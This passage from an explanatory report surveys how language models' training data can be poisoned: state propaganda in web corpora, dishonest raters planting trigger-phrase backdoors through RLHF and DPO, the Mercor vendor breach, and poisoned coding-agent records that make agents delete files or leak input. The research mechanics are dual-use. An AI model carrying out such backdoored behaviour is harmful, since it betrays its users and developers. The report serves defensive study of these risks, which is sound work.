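Some of the later audits have been much larger, but their headline figures differ even more. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in December, blame the high rates in earlier work on small, opaque sets of questions. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and put them to five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to the propaganda questions aligned with the Kremlin's narratives, and the share was even lower for the news questions.

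The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hadn't covered. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, including answers that named the source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers.

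Demos, a British think tank, asked five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

| Audit | Answers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 450 | Repeated a false claim from the network | 34% |
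| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Demos | 3,000 | Supported or amplified the foundation's claims | about 17% |
| GDI | 256 | Repeated a claim from a data void, with or without a warning | about 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | nearly 90,000 | Aligned with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

These figures are compatible because the audits chose different questions and counted different things. The wording of a query also affects the results. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 300 queries to chatbots in 2025. The chatbots brought up Kremlin-attributed sources in response to almost a quarter of the queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views and just over 10% of the neutral ones. Greene and Shapiro's figure is probably the best guide to what an ordinary user would see, while GDI's is probably the best guide to what happens when someone asks about a rumour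 that only Russian outlets have reported.

The Pravda network may account for very little of this. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 chatbot answers to questions about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations. Chatbots relied far more on openly Russian sources such as Sputnik and the Russian foreign ministry, as Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) explains, and most of all on bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia. This is a poor result if the network aims to get its own pages cited, but if it aims to spread RT's stories, a citation of RT works just as well.

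### Learned in training or found by search?

A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have learned it in training, which would be data poisoning, or found it through a live search. A company can block a domain from its search results at any time, but DFRLab warns that removing something from a finished model may require a full and very expensive retraining.

The obvious test is to ask one model the same questions with search on and with search off. The questions should cover claims that appeared only on Pravda sites before the model's training data ended, and invented claims that nobody has published, to show how often the model agrees with any confident suggestion. An older model, trained before the claims appeared, would be a further comparison. Nobody appears to have published this test for the Pravda network.

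The limited evidence points mostly to search rather than training. Russia's defence ministry announced on 19 July 2026 that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When GDI asked Mistral whether this had happened, it answered in one session that it had, "as of August 2026". The claim was almost certainly too new for the model to have learned in training. In the Latvian study, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the news agency RIA Novosti shortly before the election, which Propastop takes as a possible sign that Claude's search or filtering had changed.

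GDI also nearly ran a version of the test. When it blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Perhaps Claude found the same claims on sites that weren't on the list, or already tended to agree with them. With only 34 answers, the difference between 10 and 13 could also be chance.

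Researchers can also look for the network's pages in training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl and found 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl favours well-linked sites, so other websites may have begun linking to the Pravda site. Even if all 40,000 articles had been in one crawl of two billion pages, they would have made up one page in 50,000, and a developer's filters would then remove many of them. Deduplication should catch many of the copied articles, but not translations.

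DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites Souly's 250-document result. But that result concerned getting a model to output gibberish after a trigger, whereas a model that trains on a claim about Ukraine also learns from everything else in the corpus on the same subject.

DFRLab also tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chatbot training, had memorised by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued the article word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of a separate Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that site. This doesn't prove that the pages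 were missing from the model's training data, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network itself this way, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

### What Chinese state media did to models

The best evidence that state publishing can influence language models through their training data comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages matching articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3%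 to 24% matched.

To measure the effect of such text, the team gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 additional pretraining on scripted news and then ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model to almost 80% of questions asked in Chinese. Unscripted state media and random Chinese web pages also made the answers more pro-government, but less so. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a few thousand articles in a real corpus, because the model was trained on them in concentrated form after its main training.

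Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Messing, one of the paper's authors, later tested current models, and all of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese. The gap alone doesn't prove that state media caused it. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) found that the language of a question also changed four open models' answers about Russian disinformation, but not always in the political direction their training language would suggest.

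Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been an unintentional by-product of media control at home. They expect it to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other training text and belongs mainly to one country. Pravda's English-language pages are far from meeting the language condition. The network's sites in smaller languages come closer, so a training effect is more plausible there, but nobody seems to have looked for one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, notes that no open study had measured how common state media is in training corpora at web scale.

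### Filtering out propaganda

Some developers already try to remove propaganda from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. The developers excluded web domains on blocklists of propaganda sites, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

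A list of domains probably wasn't enough because propaganda gets copied to other sites. In the Chinese data, only 12% of the documents that Waight's team matched came from a known government or news site, and the rest were on other sites with the same wording. Deleting whole topics catches more of these copies, but it also removes honest reporting in Russian, including Russian journalists' criticism of the war. A model trained on what remains would have less information about the subjects propagandists care about most, and would depend more on live search results.

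## Paid raters who label preferences

Filtering propaganda out of web data does not protect a developer from dishonest people it pays to compare a chatbot's answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) asked whether such a rater could plant a backdoor that makes the finished assistant comply with any harmful request. About 200 dishonest ratings could corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the assistant took about 2,100.

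### From a dishonest rating to a harmful answer

The rater writes a harmful request and adds a secret phrase at the end. The model generates two answers, and the rater marks the more harmful one as better. The developer then trains a reward model on this comparison along with those from other raters.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison pushes the scores of the two answers towards the rater's choice, and the push is stronger when the reward model gave that choice a lower probability. If refusing scores two points above complying (an 88% chance of being preferred), an honest comparison pushes with a strength of 0.12 and a dishonest one pushes the other way with 0.88. Honest comparisons normally outweigh dishonest ones because there are many more of them. But no honest rater writes "marmalade lighthouse", so no honest comparisons counteract the ones that train the reward model to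 score harmful answers higher after that phrase.

The assistant then practises on prompts through reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr used a standard method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which favours answers with a high value of

score − β × drift

The reward model gives the score. Drift measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. The developer reuses the raters' prompts at this stage, so some prompts contain the secret phrase. If the assistant happens to comply with one of these, it gets a high score and becomes more likely to comply next time.

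### What it took to poison each stage

Rando and Tramèr used the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data. They simulated a malicious rater by adding a trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapping their preferred and rejected answers. They trained the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. The table shows how often the reward models scored the safer of two answers higher when the prompt contained the trigger.

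| Comparisons poisoned | Number (approx.) | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

When the trigger was present, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward models' average accuracy from about 75% to 44%, slightly worse than chance. With 5% poisoned, the models scored the harmful answer higher in more than 70% of pairs. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% at every poisoning rate, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

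The researchers then trained assistants with the poisoned reward models and gave them 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared at a 5% poisoning rate and was stronger at 10%. It also worked on harmful topics that were not in the training data. Compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but also more general.

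### Why the second stage resists

During reinforcement learning, the rater contributes only the prompts. The assistant has to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before training can reward it, and an assistant that usually refuses harmful requests will seldom do so. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only 212 prompts give it the opportunity, and the reward is small because the reward model scores harmful and harmless answers almost equally. At 5%, there are ten times as many opportunities, and the reward model favours harmful answers much more strongly.

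Rando and Tramèr suggest a further reason. Honest raters often disagree, so the training method already has to tolerate many contradictory labels and may tolerate dishonest ones too.

Two variations lowered the requirement to 3%. In one, the assistant trained on all the prompts twice. In the other, the poison covered only requests about murder, and the backdoor rarely worked on other topics. Two passes at 3% include about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the 2,130 in a single pass at 5%, but the resulting backdoor was weaker. The researchers take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. The evidence is weak, since repeating a prompt differs from adding a new one and they never varied the size of the dataset. If the share is what matters, a rater who needed to poison 5% of a million comparisons would have to poison 50,000.

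The attack also depends on how the developer organises the work. Rando and Tramèr assume that the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, that the developer reuses the prompts, and that nobody checks for dishonest labels. If someone else rated the enthusiast's prompts, that person would prefer the refusals and teach the reward model to ignore the phrase. If the developer used new prompts for reinforcement learning, the assistant would never meet the phrase there. (Unpaid feedback from users may have even fewer checks.)

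### Training directly on the comparisons

With DPO, the developer trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so no second stage can weaken the poison's effect. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three 7-billion-parameter models using the same Anthropic data. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

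The 0.5% figure applies only to an attacker who knows which comparisons to poison. The team trained a model on the clean data, used it to score every comparison, and poisoned the ones with the highest scores. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts were after five passes through the data.

| Comparisons poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by score |
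|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

A rater can't see the whole dataset or train a model on it, so the random column is closer to a rater's position. Poisoning a random 0.5% of examples had no visible effect, and matching the effect of a selected 0.5% took about 4%. Selecting the most harmful examples made little difference to Rando and Tramèr's reward models, so DPO seems more vulnerable to a well-informed attacker.

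Poisoning even a large share of preference pairs may have a limited effect. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs learned to rank the planted answers higher, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote. This may be because DPO makes one answer more likely relative to another, and both can remain unlikely.

### Choosing which labels to flip

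An attacker who can change other people's labels doesn't need to write prompts or use a trigger. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied how to choose the labels in a simplified mathematical version of DPO. In that version, flipping a given label always changes the direction of training by the same amount, however far training has progressed. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each flip in advance and look for the smallest set that adds up to the desired change. To make a chosen target model the exact result of training, the attacker needs at least

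number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

where G measures how strongly the clean data pulls the model away from the target, and β is a DPO setting that limits drift. Doubling the dataset with similar comparisons would roughly double G, so the attacker would need about twice as many flips. This again suggests that share matters more than number, at least for an attack without a trigger. Yang's team tested the method on synthetic data and public preference data, but did not use it to corrupt a chatbot.

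In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in the training data of reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They identified internal features related to safety and used them to rank about 102,000 comparisons. Flipping the labels on a small number of top-ranked comparisons substantially lowered the models' safety scores but hardly affected their scores for ordinary chat. A defender can use the same ranking to remove unhelpful comparisons from the bottom.

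*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that removes, or gives less weight to, the comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if flipped. The defender has to guess the maximum number of flips but doesn't need to know which labels are false. However, most of the removed comparisons will usually be honestly labelled, and flips among the remaining ones still have an effect.

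These attacks require access to the whole dataset. An insider or someone who had broken into a data vendor might have that access, but a rater can falsify only their own labels.

### How much one rater can supply

The size of the workforce that rated the dataset Rando and Tramèr poisoned is public. Anthropic hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). At one point, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If the harmlessness comparisons were divided the same way, one of these people could have poisoned 0.5% of them by falsifying one rating in eight. Two could have poisoned 5% by falsifying most of their ratings.

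(Workers on the harmlessness task actually had to pick the more harmful answer, so a saboteur would have picked the safer one.)

Time also limits how many comparisons a rater can label. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes an article about Google's raters, one of whom saw the time limit for each task fall from 30 minutes to 15. At 15 minutes each, 212 comparisons would take 53 hours, and 2,130 would take about 13 weeks of full-time work.

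Some workforces are now much larger. OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) refers to agencies that manage 10,000 or more. If 10,000 people contributed equally to one dataset, it would take 50 conspirators to poison 0.5% of it and 500 to poison 5%.

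Individual projects can be much smaller. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Katya, a writer who joined a project with several hundred people through the data company Mercor. An AI interviewed her, and she then had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. If 300 people contributed equally to a project, each would supply a third of a percent of the data, and 15 would supply 5%. But Katya's managers referred to the developer only as "the client", so a rater who wanted to sabotage a particular company might not know which projects were for that company.

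Many raters also don't write the prompts. One of the Google raters described receiving a prompt from a user or a machine, together with two answers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that some workers write prompts while others evaluate answers to prompts they didn't write.

Collusion is much harder when the people who write prompts don't also rate the answers to them. If 70 people share the work equally and each rates answers to their own prompts, four conspirators could poison 5% of the comparisons. If the developer assigns the prompts at random, the conspirators can use their trigger only when one of them wrote the prompt and one of them rates the answers. They would then need 16 people, since (16/70)² is about 5%. A lone rater could instead choose a trigger that already appears in other people's prompts, such as a company's name, but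 could not control how often it came up.

### Checking the raters' work

Bai's team checked workers mainly by reading some of their conversations, and did not screen them for agreement with others. When the researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own, about 63% matched, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a rater with average agreement flipped one label in eight, that rater's agreement would fall only to about 60%, which would be hard to notice in a few hundred comparisons. The team would be more likely to catch the rater by reading the conversations, because it looked for variety and "marmalade lighthouse" would be hard to miss if it kept appearing at the end of one person's messages.

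Stricter checks limit how many labels a rater can sabotage. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a data company reviewed each rater's batch, and the researchers then checked at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. A rater could flip about a tenth of the labels in a batch and still expect to pass, provided the rest were acceptable. *BeaverTails* (2023), another safety dataset, had 70 full-time raters. In a team of that size, the 90% rule would limit each rater to poisoning about 0.14% of the dataset, so poisoning 0.5% would take four people and poisoning 5% would take half the team.

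Not every developer filters raters by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts an OpenAI project that did with Anthropic's 2022 project, which did not. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters who seem unreliable can therefore change what a model learns about harm, even if nobody was dishonest. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use them to screen applicants.

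*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how some platforms mix in test questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each rater. This should catch careless workers, but it would miss a saboteur who lied only when a prompt contained a secret phrase, because the test questions would not contain that phrase.

Giving the same item to several people works better, since honest raters can outvote a lone saboteur. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight workers label each Reddit post's stance on Brexit. Some labelled posts without reading them, although all had approval rates of at least 98% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers caught them by comparing each worker's labels with the majority label of the other seven. But eight labels cost about eight times as much as one, and the method fails if enough workers collude.

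Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly argue that if shared stressful working conditions shift honest raters' judgments in the same direction, checking whether the raters agree will not reveal the shift. They also note that preference datasets don't reliably record who supplied each label, which would make it harder to trace a dishonest rater later.

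### Fraud by people who want to be paid

No case of a paid rater deliberately poisoning a model appears to be publicly known. The reported frauds involve people trying to earn money with little effort or under someone else's name.

Internal documents from the data company Scale AI show that contractors on a project for Google submitted gibberish, false information and AI-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. Many still got paid, according to Futurism. In a statement quoted in *AI Management* (2025), Scale AI replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. In September 2026, Cox reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work.

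There is also a black market in verified accounts on rating platforms. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people who rent or buy accounts registered in richer countries, where the pay is higher. Reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it, so some of the offers are scams. A man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Scale AI's platform Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies every contributor's identity and looks for suspicious behaviour.

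If one person can control 40 accounts, estimates that count each account as a separate person understate how much of the data one person can supply. On a project where 300 accounts contribute equally, 40 would supply 13% of the data. But Outlier apparently noticed these accounts, and a saboteur would have to keep the work good enough to avoid attention.

Careless ratings do a different kind of damage from dishonest ones. In the earlier example, nine raters in ten preferred the plain answer about taps. If a fifth of the ratings were random, that answer's share of the votes would fall to 82%, and the gap between the scores would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.5. The reward model would still score the right answer higher. AI-written ratings could be harder to detect than random ones, because raters who all used the same chatbot would share its biases and agree with one another.

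The lack of known sabotage is only partly reassuring, because a successful saboteur's labels could pass for honest disagreement. But nobody has shown that a hostile rater has ever joined a developer's workforce. Duan and colleagues call such access "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

### Finding the trigger, or doing without raters

A developer who suspected a backdoor could search the finished model for the trigger. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, invited researchers to do this with five poisoned versions of LLaMA-2. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The two best entries compared the five models to find words that one model represented differently from the others, but a developer would rarely have several models that differ only in their poison. The contestants also knew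 that every model had a backdoor, and the organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, five times the lowest rate that produced the backdoor in the original experiments.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers needs no outside preference labels, so a dishonest rater has nothing to falsify. Automatic checking is harder to apply to requests for advice or advertising copy, where people have to decide what counts as a good answer.

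## Data vendors and publishers of shared datasets

The company that hires raters holds all their labels before the developer receives them, so someone who ran the company or broke into it could change far more training data than a single rater, who can falsify only their own labels. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, the data company behind the project that Katya joined. As far as anyone has reported, they only stole data. If they could also have changed it, they might have affected several developers' models through one supplier.

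### The Mercor breach

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers, bankers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data in their fields. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* explains that developers buy this data because models still struggle with subjects where they have little good training data. Mercor's customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

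The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had apparently compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code, and obtained a maintainer's login details. It used these to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They were online for about 40 minutes on 24 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), though The Next Web gives the date as 27 March. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud keys and database credentials from the computers it ran on and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month, which is normally about 90,000 every 40 minutes, though many would be of older versions.

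Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside investigators were examining the breach, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It posted samples, including what looked like internal Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The asking price for a copy was allegedly $1 million. Nolan could not establish how the gang got the data. The Next Web presents the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* says Mercor had not validated the claim.

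Court filings and the hackers' claims list 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These add up to the full four terabytes, so it is unclear whether the hackers got much finished training data. They may still have learned the methods Mercor's customers use to select and label their data, which the customers keep secret from one another.

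Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. On 1 April, plaintiffs in a class action accused Mercor of failing to protect the personal details of more than 40,000 people.

None of the coverage from April 2026 mentions altered training data. The entry in the OECD's incident database, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, records only exposed data and Meta's pause. In *Explained the Mercor hack April 2026* (2026), the security firm Halborn suggests that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help someone poison it later. The investigation was still under way when these reports appeared, so they can't rule out that someone altered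 the data. But Lapsus$ announced the theft within a week, and anyone who wanted altered data to go unnoticed would probably have kept quiet.

### If the hackers had been able to change the data

Nobody has reported whether the credentials stolen from Mercor let the attackers change files or only read them. If they could change files, they would have had several advantages over the poisoners in earlier sections.

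Poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset would not have to get past a crawler or a quality filter, and the dataset is much smaller than a pretraining set. Changing 200 examples in a fine-tuning set of 20,000 would poison 1% of it, while the same 200 would make up about 0.000006% of the web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Because post-training comes last, there is also less training on clean data afterward that might weaken the poison.

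The attackers could also read the whole dataset before deciding what to change. In Pathmanathan's DPO experiments, poisoning a carefully chosen 0.5% of comparisons did about as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, the attackers would need to change 500 instead of 4,000.

An intruder who breaks into a vendor doesn't automatically poison the data of every developer it serves. Mercor makes separate datasets for each customer, so an intruder would have to alter each one, although a single break-in might give access to them all. The intruder would also have to act after the contractors had finished their work and before the developer collected it. Copies that the developer already held would stay clean, and comparing the altered data with them could expose the change.

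### Vendors and anonymous uploaders

A dishonest vendor can write poisoned examples itself and approve them in its own quality checks, and there may be no clean original to compare them with. But a vendor caught doing this could expect to lose every customer. Meta stopped working with Mercor over a theft that Mercor had not even intended. A single dishonest employee of the vendor has less to lose, much like an insider at the developer.

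If hackers break into an honest vendor, the vendor can look for the damage by comparing its files with the contractors' original submissions, provided the hackers haven't changed those too.

A third kind of supplier gives datasets away on a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account. The otter enthusiast could upload 20,000 plumbing questions with good answers, a few hundred of them containing "marmalade lighthouse". If somebody noticed, the enthusiast would lose only an account. But the dataset would have no effect unless a developer chose to train on it, and researchers anywhere could inspect it first. It may be easier to add poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes the attack this way.

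### Poisoned datasets and coding agents

In one experiment, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned 200 of 20,000 examples in Open Thoughts, a public dataset of worked programming problems, to make a model load the wrong software package whenever it wrote a program to collect data from websites. An attacker could then publish malware under that package's name. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, although none of the poisoned examples involved collecting data from websites. A developer who noticed the problem and searched the dataset for such examples would therefore not find the cause.

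Microsoft researchers studied agents that run commands on a programmer's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned finished model can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that article, measured how much poisoned data this takes.

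Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 records of a large model solving programming tasks. Each record covered the whole task, including the files the model read, its reasoning and the commands it issued. In the poisoned records, the model issued a harmful command after reading something that contained a trigger. The commands deleted the user's work, leaked everything the user typed at the command line, or let an attacker connect to the computer. For each poisoned record, the team added a clean copy without the trigger, so that a model trained on the records would learn to issue the harmful command only when the trigger was present.

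The team fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on new tasks of the same kind and on five well-known software projects that were not in the training data. The paper's poisoning rates are relative to the 2,400 clean records, so the table also gives poisoned records as a share of all records, including the extra clean copies.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned records (approx.) | Share of all records | Success on similar tasks | Success on unfamiliar projects |
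|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 240 or fewer | 8% or less | above zero in some cases | 0% |
| 25% | 600 | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

(The first row covers only the command that leaked what the user typed.)

These rates are much higher than the 1% in *Thought-Transfer*, though the 240 poisoned examples that failed here are slightly more than the 200 that succeeded there. A model probably learns to change one package name in a familiar kind of program more easily than it learns to spot a rare string in an unfamiliar project and respond with a particular command.

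The attacker in *Kerkoporta* also has more control than someone who only uploads a dataset. They choose the training method and publish the finished model, so the attack counts as model poisoning under the definition in the first section. A developer who downloaded only the records could mix them with other data. If the 4,800 records from the 50% condition went into a fine-tuning set with 140,000 others, the poisoned share would fall from 25% to about 0.8%. The experiment can't show whether the backdoor would survive this dilution, because the number of poisoned records and their share always rose together.

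Two of the findings are relevant to someone who only uploads data. First, the backdoor barely worked on unfamiliar projects unless the model's written reasoning acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, success fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Anyone who read one of the successful records would probably notice the poison. But the paper cites earlier work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so developers can't rely on poison being this obvious.

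Second, later training on ordinary programming tasks did not remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning had lowered the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9%, and the attack's success rate also rose slightly, to 96.2%. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and hardly recovered. A developer might discard a dataset that made a model worse, but would have little reason to suspect poison, since clean fine-tuning can also lower small programming models' scores by about five points.

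Public hubs can't easily screen for poisoning. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that their scanners look for malicious code that runs when someone loads a file. The scanners can't detect behaviour a model has learned, and a plain-text dataset contains no such code for them to find.

### Backdoors in graded tasks

Some vendors sell tasks with automatic checks, for reinforcement learning. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that someone can plant a backdoor through the wording of such tasks without touching the checking code. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

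Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem, such as a math problem, with a harmful request. The trigger was a long set of instructions that allowed the model either to respond to both or to refuse and stop. The checker graded only the answer to the ordinary problem. A model therefore scored 1 if it complied and solved the problem, and 0 if it refused, because it stopped before giving an answer.

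The training method compares several attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt the value

A = (r − mean) / s

where r is the attempt's score, the mean is over all attempts at that task, and s is their standard deviation. Guo and colleagues used eight attempts. Suppose two of them comply and solve the problem and six refuse. The mean is then 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the two that comply get +1.7 each and the six refusals get −0.6 each. Training makes compliance more likely next time. If all eight refuse, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

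Dishonest raters faced the same obstacle in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. Guo's team got around it by testing candidate tasks on other models and keeping those that produced both compliance and refusal. When they skipped the check that a response was both harmful and correct, success on one set of harmful requests dropped from 59% to 9%.

The team mixed 200 poisoned tasks into sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems, so about 2% of tasks were poisoned. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers when the trigger was present, before and after training on mathematics.

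| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

With the science and programming tasks, the poisoned models gave harmful answers 61% to 76% of the time. Their mathematics scores and their safety without the trigger were about the same as after clean training. The attack worked about equally well when the researchers changed the number of clean tasks but kept the number of poisoned ones fixed, which matches what Souly's team found for other kinds of training.

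A vendor of example answers would need even fewer poisoned items. On the smallest model, 50 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning had roughly the same effect as 200 poisoned graded tasks. But the backdoor from graded tasks carried over better to new kinds of harmful request (82% success, against 39% for 200 fine-tuning examples) and held up better against two backdoor defences.

The main weakness, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that the trigger is long, which makes it easier to detect. Anyone reading one of these tasks would also wonder why a mathematics problem came with a harmful request. A vendor that wrote the checking code might not need such odd prompts. It could, for instance, write tests that pass only programs with a particular flaw. Guo and colleagues did not test this.

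### What a buyer can check

The simplest check is to read some of the data. If a set contains k poisoned examples and the buyer reads a random share f of it, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

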